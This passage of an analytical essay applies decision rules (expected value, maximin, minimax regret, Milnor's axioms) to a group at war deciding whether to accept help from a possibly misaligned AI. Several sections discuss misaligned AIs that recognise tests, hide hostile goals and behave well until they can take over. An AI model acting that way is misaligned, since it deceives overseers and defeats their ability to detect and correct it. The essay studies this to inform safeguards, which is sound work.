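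None of this helps unless withdrawal works. Suppose the group accepts help in full and, with probability *f*, notices a misaligned AI in time to withdraw and suffer only ordinary defeat. Accepting then scores 40*f* instead of 0 when the AI is misaligned. At a threshold of 45, accepting with warning signs beats limited help only if *f* is above about 58%, even assuming no false alarms, each of which would forfeit a victory.

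*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) simulates a roughly similar rule, though it is based on updating probabilities instead of RDM. The rule reduced an AI's authority when its behavior got worse and restored it when the evidence improved. It would give little protection against an AI that behaved perfectly until it had enough power to win. The water agency had an easier problem, since a drought can be detected before the reservoirs are empty.

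### How far anyone has taken this with AI

Proposals to use these methods for AI go well beyond the studies done so far. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that experts who rely on prediction can lose the public's trust and hinder good decisions in times of rapid change. He recommends using several models, learning along the way, and working out robust solutions with the people affected. He is making a general argument about a society in transition and does not analyze any decision about AI.

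*Rebooting AI Governance* (2023), an online post, outlines how to simulate AI developers, regulators and the public under thousands of scenarios, with existential risk as one example, but doesn't build the model. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect what to do if prevention fails. The policies already contain triggers, such as test results showing dangerous abilities, which require stronger safeguards, but these are internal to each company. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies, cloud providers and government agencies would state in advance how they would respond to particular scenarios, perhaps posting bonds that they would lose if they failed to act. A group that accepted an AI's help could file its conditions for withdrawal in the same way, which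 would make them harder to abandon in the middle of a war.

Researchers have begun to simulate AI policy, as in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026). RAND says it uses RDM for water, energy and coastal planning, but for crises involving very advanced AI, its researchers have mainly reported role-playing exercises. Rich Girven counts 52 runs of nine scenarios, intended to prepare for such crises rather than predict them.

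*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which players acting as the president's security advisers face a huge cyberattack and learn only later that uncontrolled AIs caused it. Across four runs, players favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, and they wanted a detailed plan ready before a crisis like this. Such exercises show what people overlook under pressure, but each run covers a single future. A robust decision making study would test the players' plans in thousands of futures, including many in which they had blamed the wrong party.

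## Testing, waiting and accepting help in stages

The group may not have to decide at once. It could test the AI further, wait while researchers make it safer, or accept a little help and see how the AI behaves. But under some decision rules, even a test that takes no time or resources can be worse than no test, and waiting weakens the group's position when the rival is gaining ground.

### Why free information usually helps

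If a group maximizes expected value, free information never lowers the expected value of its choice. I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Savage's 1954 book.

Suppose the group puts the chance of misalignment at 35%, so that accepting is its best option, worth 65. Someone offers a free test that an aligned AI passes 95% of the time and a misaligned AI 30% of the time.

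- The AI passes with a probability of 0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.30, or about 72%. Misalignment is then about 15% likely, and the group accepts, which is worth about 85.5.
- The AI fails with a probability of about 28%. Misalignment is then 88% likely, and the group refuses, which is worth 40.

The average is about 72.9, so the test is worth almost 8 points.

The general proof compares choosing after the result with choosing before it. If *P*(*k*) is the probability of result *k*, and *E*(*c*, *k*) is the expected value of option *c* after that result, then

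Σ *P*(*k*) × [ max over *c* of *E*(*c*, *k*) ] ≥ max over *c* of [ Σ *P*(*k*) × *E*(*c*, *k*) ]

The right-hand side is the value of choosing now and keeping to that choice. The left-hand side can't be lower, because after each result the group can still take the option it would have chosen without the test. If no result would lead the group to a better option, the two sides are equal and the test is worthless.

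The theorem is about averages, so a particular result can still be bad news or mislead the group. In the example, 30% of misaligned AIs pass the test, and the group gives them full powers. The group must also be willing to act on the result.

### A test that makes the group less sure

Good's theorem can fail for a group that uses a set of probabilities. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, imagine two urns with ten marbles each. Together the urns hold ten black and ten white marbles, but nobody knows how the colors are split between them. A fair coin selects an urn, someone draws a marble from it, and a player can bet that it is black, winning 3 if it is and losing 1 if it isn't. The chance of black is 50%, so the bet is worth 1 on average.

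If the player first learns which urn the coin selected, the chance of black could be anything from 0% to 100%. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which ranks options by their lowest expected value, the bet is then worth −1, so she declines it and gets 0. She can foresee this before the coin lands, and because not learning the urn is worth 1 to her, she would pay up to 1 to avoid free information.

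A safety test can have the same effect if nobody knows how well a misaligned AI hides. Suppose the probability interval is 5% to 65% and an aligned AI still passes 95% of the time, but a misaligned one passes anywhere from 10% to 100% of the time. If *p* is the probability of misalignment before the test and *m* is a misaligned AI's chance of passing, the probability after a pass is

*pm* / [ *pm* + 0.95(1 − *p*) ]

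The lowest value comes from *p* = 5% and *m* = 10%, and the highest from *p* = 65% and *m* = 100%. A similar formula, with 1 − *m* and 0.05 in place of *m* and 0.95, gives the range after a failure. The table compares this test with the earlier one:

| | Misaligned AI passes 30% of the time | Misaligned AI passes 10% to 100% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 5% to 65% | 5% to 65% |
| After a pass | 1.6% to 37% | 0.6% to 66% |
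| After a failure | 42% to 96% | 0% to 97% |

Either result of the second test widens the interval, which philosophers and statisticians call *dilation*. A pass could mean that the AI is safe or that it hides its misalignment well. A failure lowers the bottom of the interval to 0%, even though it looks alarming, because if misaligned AIs always pass, only an aligned one could have failed.

Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the group takes limited help without the test, because the lowest expected value of limited help is 47.25. It would also take limited help after a pass. After a failure, that lowest expected value falls to about 36, so the group would refuse.

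Before the test, however, the group prefers a plan to take limited help whatever the result. The lowest expected value of a plan to refuse help after a failure is only 46.7. In the worst case for that plan, misaligned AIs always pass, so every failure is a false alarm that makes the group turn down a faithful adviser. Once the AI has failed, the worst case is instead that most misaligned AIs fail, so the group abandons its plan to take limited help.

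This is *dynamic inconsistency*, which means preferring one plan in advance and a different action when the time comes, even though the plan allowed for everything that has happened. A group that foresees this would give up as much as half a point to avoid the free test. That is very little, but it is odd to give up anything.

Bradley and Steele think it is irrational to pay to avoid evidence, since a sensible person would just ignore evidence that didn't help. They explain the behavior by comparing a set of probabilities to a committee. By Good's theorem, each member would want the evidence if she alone controlled the later choice, but she may oppose getting it because she expects the committee to react badly. This could easily happen in a real cabinet, where a minister who believes that misaligned AIs always pass a test would expect it to produce only false alarms, and so would have a reason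 to block it.

Bradley and Steele prefer the unanimity rule, which excludes an option only if another is better at every probability in the set. They prove that the rule never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence, though it sometimes permits doing so. But after a failure in the example, the rule would permit all three options in the base table.

Experimental evidence is mixed on whether people avoid information in this way. Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, had people bet $20 on a ball drawn from an urn with 50 balls of each color. A computer then reported the ball's color, and a chip drawn from a bag with an unknown mixture of chips determined whether the report was true. Any report should make the bet less attractive to people averse to ambiguity, but most of them valued the bet exactly as before and typically gave the report zero value. But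 Pasichnichenko and Kops, in *Testing Negative Value of Information and Ambiguity Aversion*, found that information had negative value when it made hedging against ambiguity impossible, and that its value was correlated with ambiguity aversion.

Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest that their subjects may have chosen the best plan in advance and kept to it. The group could do the same by taking limited help even after a failure. But the ministers would have to explain why they were still taking advice from an AI that had just failed a safety test. Their reason would depend partly on what they would have done if it had passed, which is no longer relevant to this AI.

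### What a useful test would need

The first test narrows the interval because the group knows how often a misaligned AI would pass. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the group would accept after a pass and refuse after a failure. The lowest expected value of this plan is about 52, compared with 47.25 without the test.

The group needs only an upper limit on how often a misaligned AI would pass the test. With the same starting interval, a pass would justify full acceptance if the group could show that this rate is below about 44%. To estimate the limit, it could train some AIs to hide a hostile goal and count how many pass. This would help only if the real AI were no better at hiding than the trained ones, which is doubtful if it is more capable, especially since some models already recognize tests.

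Even a test of unknown quality can lead advisers to agree if their disagreements about the AI and the test offset each other. Suppose one adviser thinks misalignment is 20% likely and that a misaligned AI would pass as often as an aligned one. Another thinks misalignment is 65% likely but that only 13% of misaligned AIs would pass. After a pass, both put misalignment at about 20%. After a failure, the first says 20% and the second 97%. Shishkin and Ortoleva construct a similar case. The group should therefore record each adviser's beliefs about the AI and the test together, because separate ranges lose the link between them.

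Running many different kinds of test won't necessarily solve the problem either. Landes and Destercke (2025) find in *On the value of varied evidence for imprecise probabilities* that varied evidence doesn't always reduce uncertainty more than similar evidence does.

The value of a test also depends on the decision rule, even when the pass rates are known. Under maximin, a test is worth nothing unless some result could rule out misalignment entirely. Under robust satisficing with a threshold of 45, accepting help after a pass and refusing it after a failure is good enough up to a 75% chance of misalignment, slightly above the 71% limit for accepting limited help.

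Minimax regret gives different answers depending on when the group applies it. If the group compares whole plans before the test, accepting after a pass and refusing after a failure has a largest average regret of 12, compared with 30 for limited help. If the group applies the rule after the test, it takes limited help even after a pass, because the regret table contains no probabilities for the result to change. So this rule can also produce dynamic inconsistency, and a group that wants to benefit from the test has to commit to its plan.

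### Keeping the option open

A group may never be able to take back control after accepting an AI's help, whereas it can usually accept later if it refuses now. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied this kind of asymmetry in 1974, using the example of developing a wild area that could not be restored. They showed that the prospect of learning more is a reason to delay an irreversible step, even for a planner who isn't averse to risk. The advantage of keeping the choice open is called *option value*.

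If the group that puts misalignment at 35% compares only accepting now with refusing forever, it accepts, because accepting is worth 65 and refusing is worth 40. But if the test with known pass rates takes three months and nothing else changes in that time, waiting for the result is worth 72.9.

The rival may win before the result arrives. If the probability of this is *d*, waiting is worth about 72.9 − 32.9*d*, so the group should wait only if *d* is below about 24%. Defeat may also be irreversible, so waiting to keep some choices open risks permanently closing off others. Accepting limited help during the three months could be a good option, since advice might slow the rival and the group can stop taking it.

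Circular A-4, the US government budget office's 2003 guidance for regulators, suggests that agencies short of data consider waiting for further study. As Sunstein reports, it also warns that "Delaying a decision will also have costs." Sunstein describes this version as in effect until 2023, but the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), a presidential order, told the budget office to reinstate it.

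Sunstein points out that agencies should in principle weigh the harms and benefits of delay, but the lack of information that makes delay attractive also means they probably can't. The group has this problem because the 24% limit depends on the 35% estimate and on the test's pass rates. It may know more about how soon the rival might win, since it can draw on spies and past wars. If the rival has an 80% chance of winning within three months, no plausible test would be worth waiting for.

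### How long to wait

Waiting can also make the AI safer, which is different from learning more about it. Bostrom calculates how long humanity should delay superintelligence if safety research reduces the risk of a fatal launch by a fixed fraction each year. The cost of waiting is again ordinary deaths, not defeat by a rival. If *p*₀ is the initial risk, *r* the rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best delay is

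*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

or zero if this is negative. With Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, the formula gives these delays in years:

| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 14 | 18 | 14 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

Higher initial risk either lengthens the best wait or leaves it unchanged. The best wait is short both when safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because the work is soon done. Long delays make sense only when the risk starts very high and progress is fairly slow. The delays would be much longer if the model also counted future generations.

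The same reasoning carries over to the base table if the rival's victory takes the place of ordinary death. Let *h* be the rate at which the rival is likely to win and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the chance of misalignment. On the two-option menu, the group should accept once that chance has fallen to

60% × *h* / (*h* + *r*)

If the two rates are equal, the group should accept once the probability falls to 30%. If the rival's rate is five times higher, it should accept at 50%, and if safety work is five times faster, it should wait until the probability falls to 10%. A group that starts at 35% would wait briefly in the first case, accept immediately in the second and wait longest in the third. The 60% break-even probability therefore applies only to a group that must choose now or never, or that can't make the AI any safer by waiting.

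Bostrom also argues that the timing of a pause matters. Until a powerful system exists, researchers can work only on weaker ones. Once it exists, they can study it directly and perhaps use it to help with safety research. Bostrom expects this research to progress very rapidly for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and then with diminishing returns. Bostrom therefore recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means moving quickly toward the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

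For the group, this would mean having the AI ready and studying it intensively before giving it any lasting powers. But Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading developer uses up some of its lead, and a group that expects to lose doesn't have one. The group might still agree with its rival on a short mutual pause, with inspectors checking that both sides' largest computing centers are idle.

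In another of Bostrom's models, the planner doesn't know the initial risk of catastrophe and gets test results along the way. That risk could be any of seven levels from 1% to 99%, all equally likely before testing. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The best policy is to launch early after repeated passes and to delay after failures.

This model assumes that the pass rates are known and that the most dangerous systems are the easiest to catch. If a misaligned AI can recognize tests, the most dangerous systems could instead be the hardest to catch. Bostrom acknowledges that the tests are better at separating "clearly terrible" systems from "not obviously terrible" ones than at measuring moderate risks. An AI that hid its intentions well would be terrible but not obviously so, and the policy would lead the group to launch it early.

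### Good conduct at low stakes

Instead of waiting, the group could grant the AI a few powers at a time and continue only while it behaves well. This brings some of the benefits early and tests the AI on real work rather than artificial tasks. But a misaligned AI has little reason to reveal itself while people can still stop it.

Suppose again that misalignment is 35% likely. Half of that probability belongs to impatient AIs, which have an even chance of misbehaving at each stage. The other half belongs to patient ones, which behave perfectly until they can win. To keep the example simple, an aligned AI never appears to misbehave. The chance of misalignment then changes as follows:

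| Stages of good conduct | Chance of misalignment |
|---|---|
| 0 | 35% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 10 | 21% |

A thousand more good stages would leave it at about 21%, because by then the group has ruled out nearly all the impatient AIs and learned nothing about the patient ones.

The stages still help, but only by catching impatient AIs. If early misconduct does no harm and leads the group to refuse further help, accepting in full after ten good stages is worth about 72 on average, compared with 65 for accepting at once. A group using Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule with an upper end of 65% would gain less confidence from the stages. If it couldn't rule out that every misaligned AI is patient, the upper end would remain at 65% after ten good stages, and the group would still not accept in full.

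The group could try to expose a patient AI by staging an early opportunity to seize power, but this works only if the AI believes the opportunity is real. Otherwise, the group learns the most at the stage when a takeover first becomes possible, and by then it may be too late to act on evidence of misalignment. The best time for a long pause is just before that stage, provided the group uses it to inspect or retrain the AI and not just to watch it behave well for a few more months.

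Accepting help in stages can also make stopping less valuable. As the AI takes over more work, the group may dismiss staff, let skills lapse and build its plans around the AI's help. If this lowers the value of withdrawing from 40 to 20, the probability of misalignment at which full acceptance and withdrawal break even rises from 60% to 80%. A group that thought misalignment 70% likely would have refused at the start but would now continue, though it has learned nothing reassuring about the AI. Each new power may also look acceptable on its own. To guard against both problems, the group could decide before the first stage which powers it will never grant, and keep enough trained people to work without the AI until it has made the final decision.

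## Where the rules agree and disagree about accepting

Each of the three options in the base table is recommended by at least one rule. The recommendation depends on the rule, any setting it needs (such as a probability or a threshold), and whether limited help is available. In the table below, the *interval rule* is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which ranks options by their lowest expected value.

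| Rule and setting | Two-option menu | Full menu |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, misalignment 35% likely | Accept | Accept |
| Expected value, misalignment 50% likely | Accept | Limited help |
| Expected value, misalignment 70% likely | Refuse | Limited help |
| Maximin | Refuse | Refuse |
| Hurwicz rule, weight of 0.3 on the best case | Refuse | Limited help |
| Minimax regret | Accept | Limited help |
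| Interval rule, 5% to 65% | Refuse | Limited help |
| Unanimity rule, 5% to 65% | No verdict | Accept or limited help |
| Smooth model, advisers at 10% and 70% | Accept | Limited help |
| Robust satisficing, threshold of 45 | Accept | Limited help |

The rules split almost evenly on the two-option menu, but on the full menu, seven of the ten rows favor limited help. Only maximin still favors refusing, though other rules would too under more pessimistic settings, such as a 90% probability of misalignment.

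This agreement depends heavily on the score of 35 for limited help from a misaligned AI. If that score were 10, every row except minimax regret would give the same result on the full menu as on the two-option menu. So ministers who want a compromise should find out how much harm a misaligned AI could do through limited help before they argue about decision rules.

In other problems, each rule selects a different option. Gulko and Leung give an example with two states and four options, which score (1, 9), (3, 6), (2, 7) and (4, 4). Maximax selects (1, 9), their own margin rule selects (3, 6), minimax regret selects (2, 7) and maximin selects (4, 4).

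### How bad defeat has to be

On the two-option menu, each of the main rules compares the score for defeat with a cutoff. Let *V*, *D* and *L* be the scores for victory, defeat and loss of control, with *V* the highest, and let *p* be the probability of misalignment.

| Rule | The group accepts if *D* is below | Cutoff when *V* = 100 and *L* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | *L* | 0 |
| Interval rule, 5% to 65% | (1 − *p*)*V* + *pL*, using the highest *p* | 35 |
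| Minimax regret | (*V* + *L*)/2 | 50 |
| Expected value, misalignment 35% likely | (1 − *p*)*V* + *pL* | 65 |

Robust satisficing fits the same pattern, with the group's threshold as the cutoff. With these settings, the four rules in the table conflict whenever defeat scores between 0 and 65:

- Below 0, the group accepts under all four.
- Between 0 and 35, it refuses only under maximin.
- Between 35 and 50, it refuses under maximin and the interval rule and accepts under the other two.
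- Between 50 and 65, it accepts only under expected value.
- Above 65, it refuses under all four.

The base table's score of 40 for military defeat is in the range where the rules split two against two. Lowering it by 6 points would change the choice under the interval rule, and raising it by 11 would change the choice under minimax regret. Few people could defend such a score to within 10 points.

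The cutoffs for maximin and expected value differ by (1 − *p*)(*V* − *L*), so the two rules disagree over a smaller range as misalignment becomes more likely. Minimax regret is less cautious than expected value when misalignment is more than 50% likely.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Small changes to the story behind the table can remove most of the disagreement on the two-option menu:

| Assumption | Maximin | Interval rule, 5% to 65% | Minimax regret | Expected value at 35% |
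|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base table | Refuse | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| The group has a one-in-three chance of winning alone | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| Loss of control scores −1,000 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Defeat scores 0 | Tie | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Refusing does not stop a misaligned AI | Tie | Accept | Accept | Accept |

If loss of control scores −1,000, the cutoff for minimax regret falls from 50 to −450, so the group refuses under that rule, as it does under maximin. Under expected value, it still accepts if the probability of loss of control is below about 5.5%.

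Defeat might score 0 if the rival intends a massacre. Refusing then scores no better than accepting in either column, and worse if the AI is faithful. Limited help also scores lower, because it often ends in defeat. With the chances of victory and takeover given earlier, it scores 50 and 0, so accepting in full dominates it.

Refusing may also fail to stop a misaligned AI, such as one that already runs the group's networks. If such an AI would take control anyway, refusing scores 40 if the AI is aligned and 0 if it is misaligned. Accepting scores 100 and 0, so it dominates refusing. The group should then look for a way to shut the AI down, an option that is not in the table.

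Refusal may also stop a misaligned AI only some of the time. If it works half the time, the break-even probability rises from 60% to 75%. Under the interval rule, the group switches to accepting once refusal would fail more than about 19% of the time. Under maximin, the group refuses as long as refusal has any chance of working.

Some disputes about decision rules are therefore disputes about payoffs. A minister may defend refusal as a precaution when her underlying reason is that she thinks permanent rule by an AI would be far worse than any defeat. With her scores, the group would refuse under all four rules, so she doesn't need to defend maximin. Her colleagues could ask whether she would still refuse given the scores in the base table, and if she would, they disagree about the rule.

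### Milnor's conditions

Comparing payoffs can't settle every dispute between the rules, so some theorists have tried to choose between them by listing conditions that a good rule should satisfy. The mathematician John Milnor did this in a RAND memorandum, *Games Against Nature* (1951), and in a 1954 paper. He considered maximin, the Hurwicz rule, minimax regret and the principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities to all possible states.

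Within a given menu, all four rank every pair of options without going in circles, ignore the labels on options and states, and prefer an option that is better in every state. They differ on these conditions:

- *Row adjunction*, better known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives: adding an option does not change how the others compare.
- *Column linearity*: adding the same amount to every payoff in one column changes nothing.
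- *Column duplication*: splitting a state into two identical ones changes nothing.
- *Convexity*: if two options are equally good, tossing a coin between them is at least as good as either.

The last row below adds a stricter condition that Gustafsson uses, which requires the group to prefer an option to any option it dominates, even if the two tie in some states.

| Condition | Equal probabilities | Maximin | Hurwicz rule | Minimax regret |
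|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row adjunction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Column linearity | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Column duplication | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Convexity | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Always prefers the dominating option | Yes | No | No | No |

Milnor also showed which conditions single out each rule. *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (Maskin, 1979) restates several of these theorems. Maximin is the only rule that satisfies the shared conditions as well as row adjunction, column duplication and convexity, and does not jump when payoffs change slightly. If convexity is replaced with the requirement that rescaling all the payoffs makes no difference, only the Hurwicz rule remains, with any weight on the best case.

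No rule can satisfy the whole list, because row adjunction, column linearity and the shared conditions already force the group to use equal probabilities. The two-option menu shows how this works:

1. Imagine a third option that scores 90 if the AI is aligned and −10 if it is misaligned.
2. Subtract 40 from every payoff in the aligned column and add 10 to every payoff in the misaligned column. The imaginary option now scores 50 and 0, and refusing scores 0 and 50.
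3. These two differ only in which column holds the 50, so they are equally good. By column linearity, they were equally good before the change.
4. Accepting beats the imaginary option in both columns, 100 to 90 and 0 to −10, so it must also beat refusing.

The argument uses no explicit probabilities, but it always favors the option with the higher total. If the group splits the misaligned column into two identical ones, the totals become 100 for accepting and 120 for refusing, so the same argument favors refusing. Anyone who accepts all the steps must therefore reject column duplication.

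### The sure-thing principle

Savage introduced the sure-thing principle with the example of a businessman who is deciding whether to buy a property before an election. If he would buy it whichever party won, he should buy it without waiting for the result. Under his broader axiom, people comparing two options should ignore any state in which both lead to the same outcome.

Suppose the group adds a column in which the rival strikes before anyone can act on the decision, so that accepting and refusing both score −50. Under the sure-thing principle, this column should make no difference. Under maximin, however, the two options now tie because they have the same worst case, so a minister could no longer use maximin to argue for refusing. Expected value satisfies the principle, but the Hurwicz rule and the interval rule violate it. This violation is why the interval rule can explain the choices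 people usually make with Ellsberg's urn.

When the only options are accepting and refusing, minimax regret handles the extra column correctly because both have zero regret there. It can fail if a third option does better in that column. If an alliance with another country would score 100 after a surprise attack and 0 otherwise, accepting and refusing tie, each with a largest regret of 150.

The principle is valid only if the choice doesn't affect which state is true. Paying the AI might make it cooperate, as with Forethought's paperclip-maker, so ministers can't rule out payment by reasoning that it wastes money whether the AI would cooperate or rebel.

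Maskin shows that much depends on what the scores mean. He requires that adding a state where all the options are equivalent must not change the choice, which is close to the sure-thing principle. This requirement, combined with row adjunction, symmetry, continuity and the stricter dominance condition, again leads to equal probabilities.

He then supposes that the scores only rank the outcomes, and drops continuity. Two rules remain, and a mild requirement of pessimism leaves only *lexicographic maximin*, which compares the worst cases and breaks ties by the next-worst. On the two-option menu, the group accepts with equal probabilities and refuses with lexicographic maximin. The choice therefore depends on whether the 40 for defeat means anything more than "better than 0 and worse than 100."

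### The independence of irrelevant alternatives

Minimax regret violates row adjunction, as in the earlier example with the option of exposing the AI. The same problem can arise when minimax regret is used with a range of probabilities. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) describes a player, Ida, who puts the chance of an opponent's move between 25% and 100%. Minimizing regret over that range, she is indifferent among three of her four actions. When one of the three becomes unavailable, she strictly prefers one of the remaining two to the other. Under the interval rule, removing an option never changes how the others rank, because each option's lowest expected value depends only on its own payoffs.

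People violate the condition more often than minimax regret does. Gulko and Leung describe an experiment in which 36% of people chose a good pen over $6 in cash. In a different group, who were also offered an unattractive pen, only 2% chose that pen, but 46% chose the good one. Adding a dominated option like the unattractive pen can't change a choice under minimax regret. But an official who wanted ministers to accept the AI's help might sway them by adding a second offer with the same powers and worse terms.

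Theorists have proposed remedies that don't require abandoning regret. Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring it against the median result in each column instead of the best. An official could then no longer make the group refuse help by exaggerating the value of a truce, because the exaggeration wouldn't change the median. The group would accept limited help either way. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* keeps ordinary regret but requires independence only from options that are never strictly best. Together with two other axioms, this requirement singles out a version of minimax regret under which the group has no reason to abandon its plan when evidence arrives.

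### Whether axioms can choose the rule

People who agree about which rules satisfy which conditions still choose different rules. TU Delft's lecture slides *Games Against Nature* (2010) treat row adjunction as particularly important and column duplication as not important at all, and so favor equal probabilities. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) calls it disturbing that different rules can give opposite verdicts, and uses axioms to choose among them. It rejects equal probabilities for violating column duplication and minimax regret for violating a consistency condition, and says there is a strong argument for the Hurwicz rule.

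Choosing axioms seems little easier than choosing a rule, but the group could at least ask which axiom would be most harmful to violate in its own case. Row adjunction is valuable if officials compete to control the menu, and column duplication is valuable if they compete to define the columns.

Gustafsson suggests making the choice of columns less arbitrary by separating two states only if some possible option would have different outcomes in them. AIs that share the group's goals and AIs that merely want payment would then count as separate states, because refusing to pay would have different results. But he expects this to produce an enormous number of states, since some possible option would have different outcomes in almost any two.

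Milnor's theorems also assume more ignorance than the group has. Under the symmetry condition, swapping the columns must not change the choice, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that a condition of this kind is absurd for someone who has probabilities for the states. A group whose evidence puts misalignment between 5% and 65% has no single probability for it, but still has no reason to treat the two columns as interchangeable.

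A more technical difficulty applies to the base table. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, show that the theorems for maximin and minimax regret need the possible payoffs in different states to overlap. In one of their examples, one option scores 0 in one state and 20 in the other, and another scores 1 in both. If no other payoffs are possible, their axioms permit either choice.

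The two-option menu has the same structure, because every payoff is at most 40 with a misaligned AI and at least 40 with an aligned one. If exposing the AI is a real possibility, with scores of 20 and 90, the payoffs overlap and the theorems apply again. So whether the axioms single out a rule depends on a possibility the group may never seriously consider.

Manski argues that theorems of this kind help to interpret choices but do not prescribe them, and he prefers to judge a rule by the results it can produce. *Econometrics For Decision Making* cites Amartya Sen's similar view that satisfying an axiom such as independence is not by itself a sound basis for judging a rule. This seems right when the consequences are so large. The axioms can still show a minister what else she must accept if she adopts a rule.

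### A divided committee

In *Great Expectations. Part II*, Chu and Halpern treat a decision rule as a function that takes a person's tastes, and sometimes her beliefs, and returns a ranking of options. Committee members can therefore differ in their scores, their probabilities or their rules, and it helps to separate these differences.

Suppose three ministers use the base table and maximize expected value, but put the probability of misalignment at 20%, 50% and 70%. On the two-option menu, two of them vote to accept. On the full menu, the first prefers accepting and the other two prefer limited help. All three prefer limited help to refusing, as would anyone who thinks misalignment is less than 86% likely, so they can unanimously rule out refusing.

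Ministers who differ only in their probabilities can always reach a decision by majority vote. Those who most prefer accepting and those who most prefer refusing all rank limited help second. With an odd number of ministers, the option favored by the minister with the middle probability therefore beats every other option head-to-head. One minister who moves from 70% to 99% can't change the result, whereas under the interval rule the highest estimate would determine it.

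Limited help can also win when the ministers use different rules. Suppose one uses maximin and most prefers refusing, another uses minimax regret and most prefers limited help, and a third maximizes expected value with a 35% probability of misalignment and most prefers accepting. In head-to-head votes, limited help beats each alternative two to one. If the only options were accepting and refusing, the same committee would accept by two votes to one, so whoever removes limited help from the agenda can change the decision.

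Unanimity is less reassuring when ministers agree for incompatible reasons, which economists call *spurious unanimity*. Suppose that on the two-option menu one minister thinks misalignment is 5% likely and scores loss of control at −1,000, while another thinks it is 55% likely and scores loss of control at 0. Accepting is worth 45 to each, so both prefer it to refusing. But if they average their probabilities and scores, misalignment is 30% likely, loss of control scores −500, and accepting is worth −80. The ministers should compare their reasons before they vote, because the first would refuse if she adopted the second's probability of misalignment, and the second would refuse if she adopted the first's score for loss of control.

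### Imposing a gamble on people who reject it

An official may want to accept the AI's help when most citizens would refuse it. Manski proposes that society decide how good each outcome is and that researchers determine which states are possible. He notes that economists who study democracies try to use the population's values rather than a dictator's, although they sometimes allow for paternalism or fairness.

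On this approach, the official should use the citizens' scores and the best available evidence about the AI. Suppose citizens score loss of control at −1,000, while she scores it at 0 and thinks misalignment is 10% likely. Accepting is worth 90 by her scores and −10 by theirs, so she should refuse. If secret test results lower her estimate to 3%, accepting is worth 67 even by their scores. Citizens who still object because they think the probability is 20% may be mistaken, and the official has a better case for overruling them. But they can't check secret evidence, and an official who wants the deal has a reason to exaggerate it.

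Manski's division leaves open who should choose the decision rule. How much uncertainty to tolerate looks more like a value than a fact, which suggests the public should choose the rule. But many citizens have never considered the question, and those who have may disagree.

Whether the official accepts or refuses, the decision imposes a result that no citizen can opt out of. Refusing imposes defeat on those who would rather risk accepting the AI's help. The case for requiring more than a bare majority to accept is that a takeover would be permanent, whereas a defeated population may eventually recover. The case against is that if the vote falls short, the group refuses by default and loses the war.

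People in neutral countries have a stronger objection. Suppose they don't care which side wins, so victory and defeat both score 100 for them, and loss of control scores 0. Refusing then dominates accepting, and it also dominates limited help if that carries any risk of a takeover. They have nothing to gain from the AI's help, so a different decision rule would not remove their objection.

The government could give its own citizens more weight, but the difference might have to be extreme. If misalignment is 35% likely, accepting means that each citizen gains 25 points on average and each outsider loses 35. If outsiders outnumber citizens by twenty to one, accepting has the higher total only if an outsider counts for less than one twenty-eighth as much as a citizen.
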